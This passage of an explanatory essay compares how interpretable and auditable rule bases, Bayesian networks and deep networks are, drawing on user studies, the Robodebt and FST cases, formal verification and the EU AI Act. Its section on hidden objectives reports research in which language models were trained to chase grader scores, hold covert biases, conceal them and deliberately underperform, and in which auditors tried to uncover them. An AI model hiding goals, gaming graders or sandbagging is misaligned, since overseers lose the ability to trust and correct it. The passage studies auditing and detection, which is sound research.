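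Participants added at least one new incorrect diagnosis in seven assessments after using ALARM alone, and in one after using it with INSITE's explanations. The share of incorrect diagnoses on a participant's list grew in six assessments without explanations and in none with them. An anaesthesiologist who reviewed the planned actions judged that participants became more confident in 31 assessments with explanations and in 19 without.

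Participants' opinions barely reflected the improvement in diagnoses. They rated ALARM's advice better than "somewhat helpful" slightly less often with explanations (31 times) than without (35 times). With explanations, they also said more often that its model was too simple (24 assessments compared with 14), although this difference could easily be due to chance. If the difference was real, it would count in INSITE's favour, because ALARM's model did leave out many possibilities.

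The trial can't show whether explanations protect doctors from bad advice. Suermondt and Cooper chose only cases in which ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first, so anything that made participants trust it more would tend to improve their answers. They also treated the 130 assessments as independent in their analysis, although only 13 people made them. They called the trial a pilot study and left open whether explanations would create false confidence when the network was wrong.

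### What people say they understand

Several other experiments with Bayesian networks measured only opinions. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021) asked 20 people to play a detective investigating a death. They saw the same evidence as a plain network and in four other styles:

- a tree of arguments
- a set of possible scenarios
- a table with three levels of detail
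- a written account of the most probable explanation

Eleven people said the plain network gave the most insight, compared with four for the scenarios and three for the written account. Twelve people reached a conclusion from the scenarios without expressing doubts. Thirteen couldn't reach one from the table, and 11 called it the most confusing style. The table was based on the method that Kyrimi and colleagues later developed for emergency doctors, so an explanation designed for specialists may not suit the public. The murder case came from the research behind the scenario method, so the choice of case could have favoured the scenarios.

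The researchers expanded this work in *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022). Nyberg and colleagues describe the later study as measuring comprehension as well as opinions. Butz's *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* (2024), however, explains that the study measured whether people felt they understood, regardless of whether they did, so a participant who confidently accused the wrong person would count as a success.

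After their quiz, Babakov and colleagues showed each participant a prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one based on factor arguments, which describe the paths from the findings to the conclusion. Most participants agreed that the explanation helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust in it.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because everyone saw the explanation second, after time to get used to the problem, and the questions before and after it were different. The analysis also covered only 88 of the 124 participants, because the researchers removed people who finished too quickly, gave unusable answers or scored below four out of five on the quiz. Some written comments are more informative. Participants noticed that the diagram showed only the final probabilities while the text described the changes one step at a time, which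 made it hard to match the two.

In Nyberg and colleagues' experiment, participants gave the interfaces with explanations average usability ratings of 58 to 60 out of 100, compared with 50 for the standard display. People with higher marks tended to give higher ratings, even though nobody had told them their marks. But the correlation was only 0.41, so a rating was a poor guide to how well a particular person had understood.

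### Explanations from language models

Many recent experiments on deep networks test explanations that the language model itself writes. This text isn't a record of the model's computation, so it could help people make better decisions without helping them understand the network.

In a trial published in 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from brief descriptions and scans. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one of three forms of advice from GPT-4, a much older model than those now in use:

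| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 percentage points |
| Five ranked diagnoses with brief reasons | 65% for the first choice, 80% for all five | +2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points |

Only the last improvement was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 19.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points and the ranked list by 9.7. Yet radiologists found the forms of advice about equally helpful, so asking which they preferred would not have revealed the best one.

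Part of the gain may have come from better diagnoses rather than better explanations, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better than the other formats. But it made no significant difference in cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong. Those cases give the fairest comparison of the formats, although they were fewer and excluded the ones where the advice differed most.

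Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot mistakes, but the results for wrong advice support this only in comparison with ranked lists. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 80% of the first choices from the ranked lists and 30% of the diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning. The group that received little or no explanation followed 31% of wrong diagnoses, about the same as with step-by-step reasoning. These percentages are uncertain because each group saw only a few mistakes, and the mistakes differed between groups.

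GPT-4's diagnosis seems to have influenced radiologists more than the quality of its reasoning. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 94% of the time if the step-by-step reasoning was faulty and 91% of the time if it was sound. Following it was right for the patient, but if radiologists had been relying on the reasoning to judge the advice, faulty reasoning should have made them more hesitant.

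Better-written reasoning can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a chest imaging study that Jiyoung Song and colleagues published in August 2026. They found that good-quality reasoning from language models encouraged readers to accept correct suggestions, but might also lead them to rely too much on incorrect ones. Expertise may offer some protection, but a patient reading the same explanation would have less of it.

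### Comparing the systems on the same task

There seems to be no published experiment in which people used a rule-based system, a Bayesian network and a deep network for the same task. The closest is a study by Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*. Ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, reviewed predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed to go into hospital. For each patient, they saw three explanations:

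- **Bayesian network.** This was a prediction model in its own right, and the clinicians saw its reasoning directly.
- **SHAP.** This method gives each finding a positive or negative share of the prediction. Here it explained a gradient boosting model, which combines many decision trees.
- **AraucanaXAI.** This method builds a small decision tree to imitate the gradient boosting model on similar patients. The tree can be turned into if-then rules.

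The clinicians rated how easy each explanation was to understand and how much it helped them decide. They preferred SHAP and found the Bayesian network neither easy to understand nor helpful, according to Orłowska's thesis on the same study, *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI* (2024). Infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP, while emergency doctors liked both SHAP and the trees. Two clinicians reviewed each patient, and Bergomi and colleagues found that no pair reached even moderate agreement in their ratings.

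The clinicians rated the Bayesian network last, behind two explanations of a model that most researchers would call a black box, which is the reverse of the usual ranking. But they were comparing the Bayesian network's own reasoning with simplified summaries of the black box. SHAP's list of contributions, for example, doesn't show how the trees combine to produce them. The clinicians might have rated the Bayesian network differently if they had seen a similar list for it.

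The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. The researchers showed the correct predictions first, to avoid putting clinicians off, and this may have made them too trusting by the time the errors appeared. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital did during the pandemic, which may not always have been best for the patient. Because clinicians saw all three explanations before saying whether they agreed, the study can't show which ones made them more likely to accept mistakes.

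A fair comparison would need three systems that make the same decisions, so that differences in accuracy couldn't affect the results. Researchers could build them from a Bayesian network with ten yes-or-no findings. They could compile the network into a decision diagram, write that out as rules, and train a deep network to copy the decisions. With only 1,024 possible patients, they could check that all three systems agreed on every one. The experiment could then run as follows:

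1. Randomly assign each participant to one system, with either a standard display or added explanations. This makes six groups.
2. Let participants study some example decisions, then hide the explanations and ask what the system would decide for new patients. This prevents them from copying the answer from the text.
3. Ask which changes to a patient's findings would reverse a decision.
4. Give participants cases to decide with the system's advice, including some where the advice is wrong. All three systems would make the same mistakes.
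5. Ask about clarity and trust separately, after the other tasks.

The experiment would need many more people than most of these studies had. If half of one group noticed a serious mistake and 65% of another did, researchers would need about 170 people in each group, or about 1,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should recruit both doctors and members of the public, since an explanation that suits one may confuse the other.

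Even this design would leave out the tasks for which people most often choose deep networks. People can write readable rules for ten named findings, but nobody knows how to write readable rules that make the same decisions as a deep network from the pixels of an X-ray. For those tasks, researchers would have to compare systems that differ in accuracy as well as in how easy they are to understand.

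## Which systems can an outside auditor check?

An auditor has to judge a whole system against a standard, often without much help from its builders. Suppose a regulator sends one to the clinic. She has five tasks, and each kind of system gives her different material to work with:

| Task | Rule base | Bayesian network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the decision logic | the rules, and how the engine combines them | the graph, the tables and the cut-off | the weights, which she can interpret only in part |
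| Replay a past case | a rerun, with a list of the rules that applied | a rerun, with every probability along the way | a rerun, with activations in place of reasons |
| Test behaviour across cases | any cases she can invent | the same, including cases with missing findings | the same, but with far too many possible images or texts to cover |
| Trace data and versions | who wrote or changed each rule, and why | the study, expert or dataset behind each number | the training data and every stage of training |
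| Compare with a standard | the text of the rules against the text of the law | the probabilities and cut-off against a required level of risk | mostly error rates and test results |

Rules have their clearest advantage in the first task. Replaying a case depends more on records than on the type of program, since any of the three programs will repeat a decision if the clinic has kept the patient's findings and the exact version of the software. The auditor can test a system without seeing inside it, as in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage example.

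Which system is easiest to check depends on the standard. If the law forbids clinics to treat smokers differently, the auditor can see the violation in the one-line rule. If the law requires referral for everyone with at least a 2% risk of cancer, she needs each patient's risk, which the Bayesian network calculates and the rule does not.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people on benefits. It used a simple rule called income averaging, which spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year. The system then calculated a debt from the difference between this average and the income the person had reported while on benefits.

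Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for the other half and correctly reports that she earns nothing. Her income for the year is $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight, so the system treats her as having hidden $500 in every fortnight she was on benefits. The rule works for people with a steady income but fails for anyone who moves in and out of work.

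An auditor could find the fault from that one case, and outsiders did. Professor Whiteford of the Australian National University warned about averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time that officials couldn't possibly have done it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that tribunals rejected averaging in many individual appeals and oversight agencies held several inquiries, but the scheme continued.

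The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in late 2019. By then the government had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It had collected more than $750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023).

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the method "patently unreliable" in her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. She had expected to learn how such a method became government policy, and was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. Witnesses described officials ignoring serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

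The fault was easy to find because the rule was simple. If a neural network had produced the debts, Whiteford could have seen that many were wrong but would have had a harder time saying why. The rule's simplicity did much less to help stop the scheme. A tribunal could cancel the debt it was reviewing, but the department went on averaging other people's incomes until a court ruled against it.

### The Forensic Statistical Tool

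New York City's crime laboratory developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2010 to interpret DNA samples that may contain material from two or three people. FST calculates a likelihood ratio, as in Keppens's criminal-evidence tests, so it uses probabilities even though it isn't a Bayesian network. A ratio above 1 means the DNA evidence supports the suspect, rather than an unknown person, as a contributor.

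The program compares DNA at several places in the genome, called loci, and multiplies the ratios it calculates for them. Suppose three loci give ratios of 50, 20 and 0.1. The third counts in the suspect's favour, and the overall ratio is 50 × 20 × 0.1 = 100. If the program leaves out the third locus, the ratio becomes 1,000.

For more than five years, defence teams tried and failed to get an expert review of the DNA software, even under a court order that would have kept its code secret. In July 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni decided in *U.S. v. Johnson* that the source code was relevant, at least for a hearing on whether to admit the expert evidence. She also issued a protective order that kept the code from the public at the time, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*.

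The review found a function, which the laboratory had not disclosed, that could drop a locus from the calculation, including one that helped the defendant. *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020) also describes the function, so its existence is not in dispute. The function's ability to drop helpful evidence does not show that it changed any verdict.

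The same fault could go unnoticed in a Bayesian network. For the smoker with a positive X-ray and normal breathing, the probability of cancer is 6.9%. If the clinic's software ignored his breathing without warning, it would give 12.9%. The graph and tables would still be correct, so an auditor who read only those would approve them.

The laboratory had also changed the code after validating it, so its tests covered a different version from the one it later used on evidence. *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) set out to measure the effect of these changes, which had seemed minor. Even when the formula is clear, an auditor can catch this kind of problem only by comparing versions of the code.

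Caproni lifted the protective order in October 2017, after the news organisation ProPublica argued that the public had an interest in the code. The laboratory estimated that it had used FST in about 1,350 cases over five and a half years. It had replaced the program at the start of 2017, so the public could read the code only after the laboratory had stopped using it. Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017) reports that the laboratory did not oppose the release and still defended the science behind the tool.

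Defence experts found the dropping function in their first review, so secrecy had been a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. With Robodebt, outsiders already knew what was wrong but lacked the power to stop it.

### Looking for a hidden objective

What a deep network has learned is in its weights, so reading its code is not enough to audit it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from the systems that graded it, whether or not this helped its users, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

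*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which four teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are too few for a firm conclusion. The exercise also can't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the data, because the three teams had both.

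*AuditBench* is a larger follow-up that other researchers can repeat. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The team taught each behaviour to some models through example conversations and to others through documents describing it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

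An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and write the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and have the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
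| Chat, and have the model continue plain text outside a conversation | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than chatting.

Tools that read or change activations were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders helped in one case, a model biased against AI regulation. The agent found that bias in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, and 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools.

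This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 exercise, in which the teams with the most access did best, because the agent never had the training data and its best tools also require special access. An ordinary chatbot user usually can't write the model's replies or turn off the conversation format. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheats on coding tests, a sparse autoencoder's output pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might learn more from the same tools.

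How the researchers had trained a model affected success more than most of the tools did. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, although all 56 models had the same design. An auditor of a commercial model wouldn't know which group it resembled, or whether it had a hidden behaviour at all. Every model in *AuditBench* had one, and the agent wasn't penalised for nine wrong guesses.

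An audit can fail if the auditor can only prompt the model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 exercise in which prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### What can an auditor prove?

Formal verification covers every case the specification allows, not just the cases somebody tries in a test. If the clinic's standard is "never refer a patient with a negative X-ray", an auditor could use formal verification to check whether any allowed case violates it.

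For the referral rule, the proof is immediate, because the rule requires a positive X-ray. With a large rule base, the auditor's software combines the rules with the statement "the X-ray is negative and the clinic refers the patient", then runs a solver, a program that searches for a patient who fits. If the solver establishes that no such patient exists, that is a proof. The search can take impossibly long in the worst case, as with the overlapping rules in decision sets, but in practice solvers handle many large problems. The software must also model how the engine applies the rules, including details such as their order or the formula for certainty factors.

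The Bayesian version is almost as easy to check at this size. When the doctor knows all three findings, smoking contributes 3.5 to the total and shortness of breath 2.1. Without a positive X-ray, the total can't exceed 5.6, and referral requires 6.8, so the network can't refer the patient. For a network with a more complicated graph, an auditor can compile the decisions into a diagram or circuit and check that instead. Zhang and Darwiche's program completed the compilation for most of its test problems. Such a proof covers only the decisions that follow from the network's tables, which may be wrong about patients.

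For a neural network, a program can also calculate the largest possible total, but it may have to work harder. Take the clinic's two-unit network, which refers a patient if X-ray + A − B is at least 2:

1. With a negative X-ray, A is between 0 and 2, and B is between 0 and 1.
2. Treating A and B separately, the program takes the largest A and the smallest B. This gives 0 + 2 − 0 = 2, which reaches the threshold, so it hasn't proved anything yet.
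3. It then splits the problem. If the patient has at most one sign, B is 0 and A is at most 1, so the total is at most 1.
4. If the patient has at least one sign, B is always A − 1, so the total is exactly 1.

Both totals are below 2, so the network never refers a patient with a negative X-ray. In a large network, the number of splits can grow exponentially.

The best tools use refined versions of these two steps, bounding and splitting, and compete every year on a common set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes these problems. One uses an image-recognition network with 138 million weights. The task is to prove that the network will still classify a particular picture correctly after small changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 numbers that make up the picture.

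A language model with two billion weights, small by current standards, has more than 14 times as many. Transformers, the design behind language models, are also harder to verify. The team that supplied the competition's image transformers deliberately made them small. They have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

Most of these image proofs also cover only images close to one particular picture. Tools can try to prove broader claims when each input is a named quantity, such as a sensor reading. In a problem from the aerospace company Collins, the network predicts how long an aircraft component will last, and the tools check that the prediction stays within a given range whenever the sensor readings stay within theirs. Nobody can write a similar specification for "refer every patient whose X-ray shows a tumour", because a tumour can't be defined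 in terms of pixels.

Rounding is a smaller problem. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round, so a result very close to a threshold can depend on the hardware or software. An auditor who replays a borderline case on a different machine may therefore get a different result.

A proof that Robodebt's software met its specification would not have helped the people pursued for debts, because the specification called for averaging their incomes. Checking FST's code against a specification that required every locus would have exposed the function that dropped loci, but only someone who had the code could have done that.

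### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, can require some of the records and access these audits depended on. It applies in stages, and an amendment in July 2026 postponed several of them.

The Act covers only systems that "infer" how to produce their outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count expert systems as AI and mention early programs for medical diagnosis, so MYCIN would qualify. They exclude programs that only carry out fixed rules written by people, without any "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Act therefore probably wouldn't cover the clinic's one-line rule or Robodebt's averaging, although other laws would still apply to both. If an algorithm had learned the same referral policy from patient records, the clinic would probably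 be using an AI system.

The definition's boundary isn't clear. The guidelines also refer to "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the expert systems they count as AI. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticised an earlier draft because its examples seemed to follow no obvious logic. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, is also disputed. The guidelines list it among methods that can fall outside the definition, while ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that the Act covers it when an authority uses it to decide who gets benefits. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

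The law's strictest duties are for high-risk systems, and they don't apply yet. Providers will have to build these systems so that they automatically log events, and supply enough information for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, sets these start dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems in sensitive areas that the Act lists in its Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits.
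- **2 August 2028** for systems that are part of products under existing EU safety law, such as medical devices. The clinic's software would belong here if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

A system in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

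The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. Without them, an auditor has less to compare a system with. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

People affected by certain high-risk decisions also have a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). This right applies to most of the areas in Annex III, so a patient probably couldn't use it against a referral system that the Act regulates only as a medical device. The right doesn't require any particular kind of model.

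It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The European Commission's *Article 86* places it in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so it is hard to say which decisions qualify.

Other transparency duties already apply, whatever a system's level of risk. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This disclosure does not show users how the chatbot reached its answer.

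The Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break the rules for these models. Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, its AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate EU-wide risks, or to judge whether the company complies if the information it already has isn't enough. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

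*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a company's model, including its weights and source code, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. This access can match everything the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

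On paper, this is far more than New York's defence lawyers had for most of the time FST was in use. The regulation's list of examples doesn't include training data, which the successful teams had in 2025, but access equal to that of employees could cover it. These powers belong to the Commission and the experts it appoints, and don't give patients, journalists or defence lawyers the right to inspect a model.

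## Can the three kinds be ranked on one scale?

Rules are usually ranked as the most interpretable, followed by Bayesian networks and then deep networks. Wentworth (2022) disputes this ranking in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the forum LessWrong. His example is one of Pearl's causal diagrams, in which the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand, but the calculations don't use the words "season" and "sprinkler", so replacing them with random strings would give the same numbers.

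### A network without its labels

Here is the referral network with random names:

| Variable | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| K7 | 10% |
| P2 | 30% |
| D9, if K7 and P2 are both "yes" | 5% |
| D9, if only P2 is "yes" | 3% |
| D9, if only K7 is "yes" | 2% |
| D9, if neither is "yes" | 0.1% |
| T4, if D9 is "yes" / "no" | 90% / 20% |
| M1, if D9 is "yes" / "no" | 65% / 30% |

Software would still calculate a 24.4% probability of D9 when P2, T4 and M1 are all "yes", but a reader could no longer tell that this is a smoker's risk of cancer. The table could just as well describe burst pipes, with K7 as a hard frost, P2 as an old pipe, D9 as a burst, T4 as a leak alarm and M1 as a damp patch on the ceiling.

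Wentworth equates interpretability with the problem of connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. Researchers who study a deep network might look for a neuron that responds reliably to trees. With a Bayesian network, they would delete the label "tree" from a variable and work out what the variable stands for. He thinks the two tasks are basically the same, and that a label mostly makes people forget there is anything to check. Suppose the clinic ticks "smoker" when a patient registers and never updates the file. Ten years after the patient quits, the network still treats him as a smoker, and nothing in the graph or tables shows the mistake.

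McDermott (1976) raised this worry long before deep learning. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, he criticised AI researchers who named parts of their programs after abilities they hoped to produce. In a passage that *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes, he warned that a researcher who calls his program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott said the researcher should instead call it "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands something.

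*Truly Part of You* discusses another of McDermott's examples, a program that represents the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND. The link looks much less impressive once STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073. According to the essay, if every symbol were renamed, nobody could work out what the program was about, because only the English names had connected it to happiness.

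The referral network does better on this test than McDermott's example because its variables correspond to columns in the clinic's records. An analyst with the records could work out most of the names from the frequencies. D9 should be "yes" for 1.2% of patients, K7 for 10% and T4 for 20.8%. P2 and M1 are both "yes" for about 30%, but among patients with D9 the figures are 82.5% and 65%, so she could tell smoking from shortness of breath. A commenter on Wentworth's post made the related objection that variables get their labels from the data, in deep learning as well.

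Wentworth's argument is stronger for variables that nobody records. The emergency doctors' network had a variable for oxygen supply to the tissues, which the doctors did not observe directly. The data have no column to compare it with, so its name shows only what the designers intended it to mean.

### Replies to Wentworth

Much of the disagreement in the comments was about what "interpretable" means. One commenter distinguished how a model's parts produce its output from whether the labels on those parts match the world. The renamed network is still easy to follow in the first sense, because a reader can see that K7 affects T4 only through D9 without knowing what the three names stand for.

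The two meanings can give opposite answers about the same program. Wentworth and a commenter discussed a hypothetical tree detector that simply looks for green pixels. They agreed about everything the program does but disagreed about whether it is interpretable. The commenter said it is, because a reader can tell in advance that it will fail in an autumn wood. Wentworth called it uninterpretable because anyone who takes its output to mean "tree" will be wrong.

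Other commenters thought the usual ranking was right for practical reasons, even if the formalism isn't what makes the difference.

A probabilistic model might do a task with fewer unlabelled parameters than a deep network. One reader wrote that if the probabilistic model needs 5 and the deep network needs 5,000, the deep network is obviously less interpretable. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, that may still be true, but saying so gives the wrong impression because nobody can understand either model.

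This seems right, but it doesn't always favour the same design. Another commenter expected flexible probabilistic models to need about as many parameters as deep learning. They need far fewer only when the modeller understands the process well, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to learn. In the referral example, the neural version has the fewest numbers. It has three weights and a threshold, while the Bayesian network has ten probabilities and a cut-off. But the Bayesian network also estimates risks and copes with missing findings, and comparing the number of parts is fair only between models that do the same job.

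A commenter argued that it would be major progress to discover that a deep network was carrying out a standard inference method on an enormous Bayesian network, even if researchers couldn't name a single variable. Someone who builds a Bayesian network knows the inference method from the start. Wentworth called this a decent argument and partly accepted it. He added that if we ignore the inference method and compare only the two graphs, both are circuits in which each part depends directly on a few others.

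The renamed referral network supports the commenter's view. Without labels, a reader can still use d-separation and trace how a finding changes the probabilities. In the clinic's two-unit neural network, the reader must first discover that the important variable is the difference between A and B. Bayesian networks have less of an advantage when they are large and learned from data, because several variables may together represent one concept that people have a word for.

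Rules and Bayesian networks may look clear because people usually write them. If an engineer chooses a meaning for every neuron in a network and sets the weights by hand, the result will be as clear as the clinic's threshold unit. On this view, deep networks are hard to interpret because their weights are learned. Wentworth replied that a fair comparison must use systems that solve the same problems, and that nobody can hand-code a model that does what deep learning does. He also thinks large programs written by people are uninterpretable for the same reason as deep networks: their variables often stop matching what they supposedly represent, which causes many ordinary bugs.

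A commenter answered that human errors of this kind are easier to fix than labels produced by an opaque process. The experience with MYCIN supports both sides. Clancey's group struggled to recover the reasons for its hand-written rules, but the people who wrote them could at least answer questions, which a training algorithm can't do.

**Learned programs.** Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that does a given task. A researcher in the field complained that Wentworth had ignored real alternatives to deep learning, such as decision trees that imitate trained models. These trees are easier to follow than the models they imitate, but they are different models. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and its user can't tell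 which explanations to trust.

Another commenter, who works on probabilistic programs, argued that a learned program can have a readable structure even if its names are meaningless, because researchers choose its building blocks. One system writes small programs that describe a series of measurements over time. A reader can tell from the program whether the series probably repeats, follows a trend or changes abruptly. Language models might later suggest names for the variables, but those names would need the same tests as descriptions of neurons.

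Sceptics doubted that the structure would stay readable in a program that described the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated. The commenter replied that large, readable models already exist, including the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. But people wrote those programs, and the commenter acknowledged that program synthesis was only beginning to reproduce people's ability to write them.

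The title of Wentworth's post is therefore too strong, because a small Bayesian network has advantages even without its labels. His argument still shows that readers should check labels, and that a clear diagram with five variables is poor evidence that a learned model with a billion variables is interpretable.

### Does the difficulty come from the design or the subject?

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) argues that deep networks are hard to understand mostly because of what they have learned, rather than because of the huge tables of numbers that store their weights, which people often blame. To predict human writing as well as GPT-4, a model has to represent a great deal of the world, so any other kind of model with the same ability would probably also be hard to understand.

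In support, 1a3orn notes that researchers have worked out the complete algorithm in some small networks, found neurons for Pokémon and Catholicism, and edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The post also argues that known alternatives could be worse. For example, brain-like systems whose units fire at different times would be harder to study than matrices that a computer processes in regular steps.

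Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, makes a similar point using the fact that tyres are usually black. There are many types of tyre, some aren't black, and even a black one doesn't look black when muddy. If programmers had to write such facts into an AI's code, the code would become too long to understand. A program that learns about tyres for itself can have short code, but what it learns will still be complicated.

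Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, cites a proof by Shane Legg that a program able to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. The proof doesn't set a minimum complexity for a program that only has to handle the clinic's patients. Wyeth describes the wider argument as speculation with scattered mathematical support.

The strongest objection in the comments on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* came from a reader who agreed that no easily readable alternative was likely, but thought that a network's design still mattered. In this reader's view, superposition and other oddities make networks harder to analyze than the subject they model requires. 1a3orn, who wrote the post, conceded that it had made interpretability sound too easy.

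In Cammarata's later work on Inception v1, changing only the network's design made nearly all the neurons in its last layer readable, so the design must have caused much of the original difficulty. This is close to the experiment needed to resolve this dispute, but it covers only one image network.

Some commenters wanted networks with separate parts and narrow, fixed connections between them. For example, one part could predict what will happen and another could judge whether that outcome is desirable. A researcher could then inspect what passes between them. 1a3orn supported this design but expected limits on how far engineers could separate the parts of a capable system.

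Another critic argued that if researchers can translate a network into readable rules, someone could have written those rules in the first place. 1a3orn replied that finding a program is a different problem from translating it. A neural network whose units output zero instead of negative numbers, as unit B does in the clinic's network, can apparently always be rewritten as a decision tree that gives exactly the same outputs. The clinic's tree has three questions, but the tree for a large network could be enormous, and an algorithm that learns trees directly might never find it.

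A commenter answered with the example of chess. Programmers wrote rules by hand for judging positions, and these worked reasonably well until programmers replaced them with neural networks that played better. This is fair evidence that people can write useful rules for a narrow subject they know well, but much weaker evidence that they can do so for ordinary language.

### Three kinds of transparency

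Settling the question about design still wouldn't give us a single scale, because a system can be transparent in one way and opaque in another. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* shows this with simulatability (following the whole model), decomposability (making sense of each part) and algorithmic transparency (for Lipton, understanding the training process).

Lipton notes that even simulatability can mean being able to follow either the whole model or a single calculation. The decision tree for 20 pairs of findings has more than a million leaves, so nobody could read it all. But one patient's route through the tree takes at most 40 questions, which a person could follow with some effort.

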